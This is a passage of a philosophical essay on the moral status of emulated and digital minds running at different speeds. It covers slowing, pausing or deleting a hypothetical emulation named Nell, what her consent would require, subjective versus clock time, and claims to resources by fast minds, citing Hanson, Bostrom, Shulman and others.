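Slowing also makes it hard for Nell to keep up with other people. At *r* = 1/1000, a friend with 50 years left to live would die after 18 of Nell's days, and a book she was writing about current politics would be out of date before she finished the first page. In his blog post *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts. They would have less awareness, wealth and influence than working emulations and would answer slowly, so others would usually be wise to ignore them.

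Institutions might ignore slowed minds too. If Nell had 30 days to appeal against a decision to delete her, at *r* = 1/1000 she would have 43 minutes of her own time to find out about it and object. Hanson thinks that giving each emulation one vote would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. With speed weighting, a slowed Nell would have a thousandth of a vote.

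There is some logic in this, because a law that lasts ten years covers ten years of subjective time for a normal-speed voter but less than four days for Nell. But a law about when people may delete slow minds could decide the rest of her life, and weighted voting would leave that law almost entirely to faster minds. It would be fairer to measure deadlines in Nell's own time, or to run her at normal speed while she prepares her case. Hanson expects that emulations will be able to change speed by moving to different hardware.

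### Slow her, pause her or delete her?

The most likely reason for slowing an emulation is to save money. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that the main costs of an emulation are computing and memory. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, but she needs about the same amount of memory. We can write the cost of running Nell for one clock year as

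*C* × (*r* + *b*)

where *C* is the cost of a year's computing at normal speed, and *b* is the speed at which computing and memory cost the same. Hanson's post reports an estimate by Katja Grace of AI Impacts that *b* is about one ten-billionth, although plausible values go up to a millionth. Even if *b* is a millionth, the price of running Nell for one day would keep her in storage for more than 2,700 years. So the cost of keeping her is a poor reason to delete her.

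Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final states of today's most advanced AI systems, so that people can revive the systems later and improve their lives. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of a system's running costs on storage may be reasonable. But for Nell, permanent storage would be no better than deletion, so the value of a pause depends on how likely someone is to restart her.

Slowing Nell saves money each year, but it doesn't buy her more subjective life. A subjective year takes 1/*r* clock years, so it costs

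*C* × (*r* + *b*)/*r* = *C* × (1 + *b*/*r*)

This is close to *C* at any speed far above *b*, so a fixed sum buys Nell about the same amount of subjective life at *r* = 1/10 as at full speed. But at the slower speed, that life is spread over ten times as many calendar years, and she has to survive any wars and computer failures that happen during them.

Suppose Nell enjoys her life and has enough money for one year of computing at normal speed. Over the next ten years, the engineers could do any of the following:

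| What the engineers do | Experience by subjective time | Experience by clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Nell now | None | None |
| Run her at full speed for a year, then pause her | 1 year | 1 year |
| Run her at *r* = 1/10 for ten years | 1 year | 10 years |

Deletion is the worst choice on both views. By clock time, running her slowly is clearly best, and Hanson's slow retirement is a bargain. By subjective time, the other two options tie, so the engineers should consider what else matters to her. If her mother is dying, she should have her year now. If she wants to see her granddaughter grow up, she should run slowly or spread her year over short visits. She might also run slowly if she expects computing to get cheaper.

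If Nell's life were so painful that she would be better off without it, and nobody could improve it, running her slowly would be the worst option by clock time. Both views would then favour deleting her, or pausing her until somebody finds a treatment.

### What consent requires

Nell should normally make these choices herself. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. They add that consent isn't always enough to protect the AI, for example if its designers made it too willing to agree.

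If Nell's virtual world slows down with her, she can't tell that anything has changed, so her not complaining is no evidence that she consented. And once the engineers have paused her, she can't withdraw her consent.

The engineers should therefore ask her beforehand, at her normal speed. She needs to know how much clock time will pass, which of her friends are likely to be alive at the end, and how likely someone is to restart her. They should also agree with her on dates when they will bring her back to normal speed and ask again. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar safeguard against harmful changes to a digital mind, in which an earlier saved version sees the effects of a change and can veto it.

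Nell also needs a reasonable alternative. Hanson's post describes emulations that have to slow down because their careers or investments have failed. If Nell agrees to run at *r* = 1/1000 only because she can't afford anything faster, her agreement doesn't show that the arrangement is fair.

In an emergency, engineers might have to act without asking. If Nell is in agony and can't answer, it seems reasonable to pause her until they can help, much as surgeons operate on an unconscious patient who would die without treatment. Deleting her would be harder to justify, because she could never object afterwards.

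### One fast mind or ten slow ones

The cost of computing also raises a question about how many minds to run. Suppose a computer can run either one emulation at full speed or ten at *r* = 1/10. This assumes that cost is proportional to speed, which Hanson thinks is probably true from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. The following comparison is new, and doesn't come from any of the works discussed here. Over 100 clock minutes, the totals are:

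| | One mind at *r* = 1 | Ten minds at *r* = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective minutes for each mind | 100 | 10 |
| Total subjective minutes | 100 | 100 |
| Total clock minutes of experience | 100 | 1,000 |

If all the minds are equally happy, the two arrangements are equally good in total by subjective time. By clock time, the arrangement with ten slow minds is ten times better, or ten times worse if all the minds are in pain instead.

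The clock view also implies that a thousand minds at *r* = 1/1000 would be better still. Only the cost of memory would stop us from adding more. If *b* is one ten-billionth, the same money could run about five billion minds with *r* also at one ten-billionth. In 100 minutes each would get through less than a millionth of a second of her own time, but the clock total would be about 500 billion minutes.

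Suppose instead that the ten minds take turns at full speed, with nine paused at any moment. In 100 minutes each still gets ten subjective minutes, but the clock total is only 100 minutes, because the pauses don't count. The subjective total is 100 minutes in every case.

Even so, it sometimes matters whether we run one mind or ten. If ten people already exist, running only one of them would be unfair to the others. If nobody exists yet, it may be better to create one person with time for a full life than ten whose lives will end in childhood.

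### Can a fast mind claim more resources?

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain so much from any sacrifice others make that utilitarians would have to give them everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some digital minds could be like this. They use the term *super-beneficiaries* for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

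One route they describe is speed. Computer processors run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so digital minds might think thousands or even millions of times faster than humans. Suppose running Nell at normal speed costs $1,000 a year. With another $999,000, she could run at *r* = 1000 and have 999 extra subjective years in that year. A human who already has good food and medical care can't buy extra years of life this way.

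(The cost would stay roughly proportional to speed at first, but Shulman and Bostrom expect each further increase to become more expensive near the limits of the technology.)

Speed also matters to people who think we have no duty to create new happy beings. Copying Nell a thousand times would mostly benefit people who don't yet exist, but speeding her up would benefit someone who already exists.

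The argument depends on subjective time, which Shulman and Bostrom think is the correct measure of what a longer life adds to well-being. Measured by clock time, the extra $999,000 buys Nell no more happiness, so a fast mind would have no special claim. But slow minds would then have very strong claims, because $1,000 could run a thousand of them at *r* = 1/1000 for a year, which would count as a thousand years of experience by clock time.

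Even if we count subjective time, when Nell could live the 999 years later at normal speed, speeding her up would only bring them forward, and they would take about the same resources either way. Speed therefore strengthens her claim most when clock time is short, for instance when her computer or her civilisation won't last.

Shulman and Bostrom's other routes don't rely on speed. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, they think there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. If those minds run at normal speed, the comparison is ten years of life against one month on both views of time.

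This doesn't mean that humans should give up everything, since many moral theories deny that we have to hand over our resources to whoever would gain most from them. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who only wants to maximise total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because an economy with digital minds would be much richer. The compromise is attractive partly because people can agree to it without first settling how to measure a fast mind's happiness.

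### Counting digital minds

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, asking them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers suggested that within five years of that, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. They warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

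They discuss this forecast under the heading "Speed", by which they mean how quickly the total grows, not how fast each mind runs. Running speed could change what the forecast implies. Suppose a million digital minds feel just as humans do but run at *r* = 1000. In each clock year, they would have as much experience as a billion humans if measured by subjective time, but only as much as a million if measured by clock time.

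In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) mainly counts individuals. He estimates there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though he thinks the true numbers could differ by several orders of magnitude. He counts any AI system with enough traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not it is conscious. He also scores each system's degree of "mindedness" on five such traits, which don't include running speed.

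Counting individuals gives a ratio of ten to one between ten minds at *r* = 1/10 and one mind at full speed, and the clock view gives the same ratio for their experience. Shiller also mentions estimating how many basic computations digital minds perform instead. By that measure the two arrangements would be equal, as they are by subjective time.
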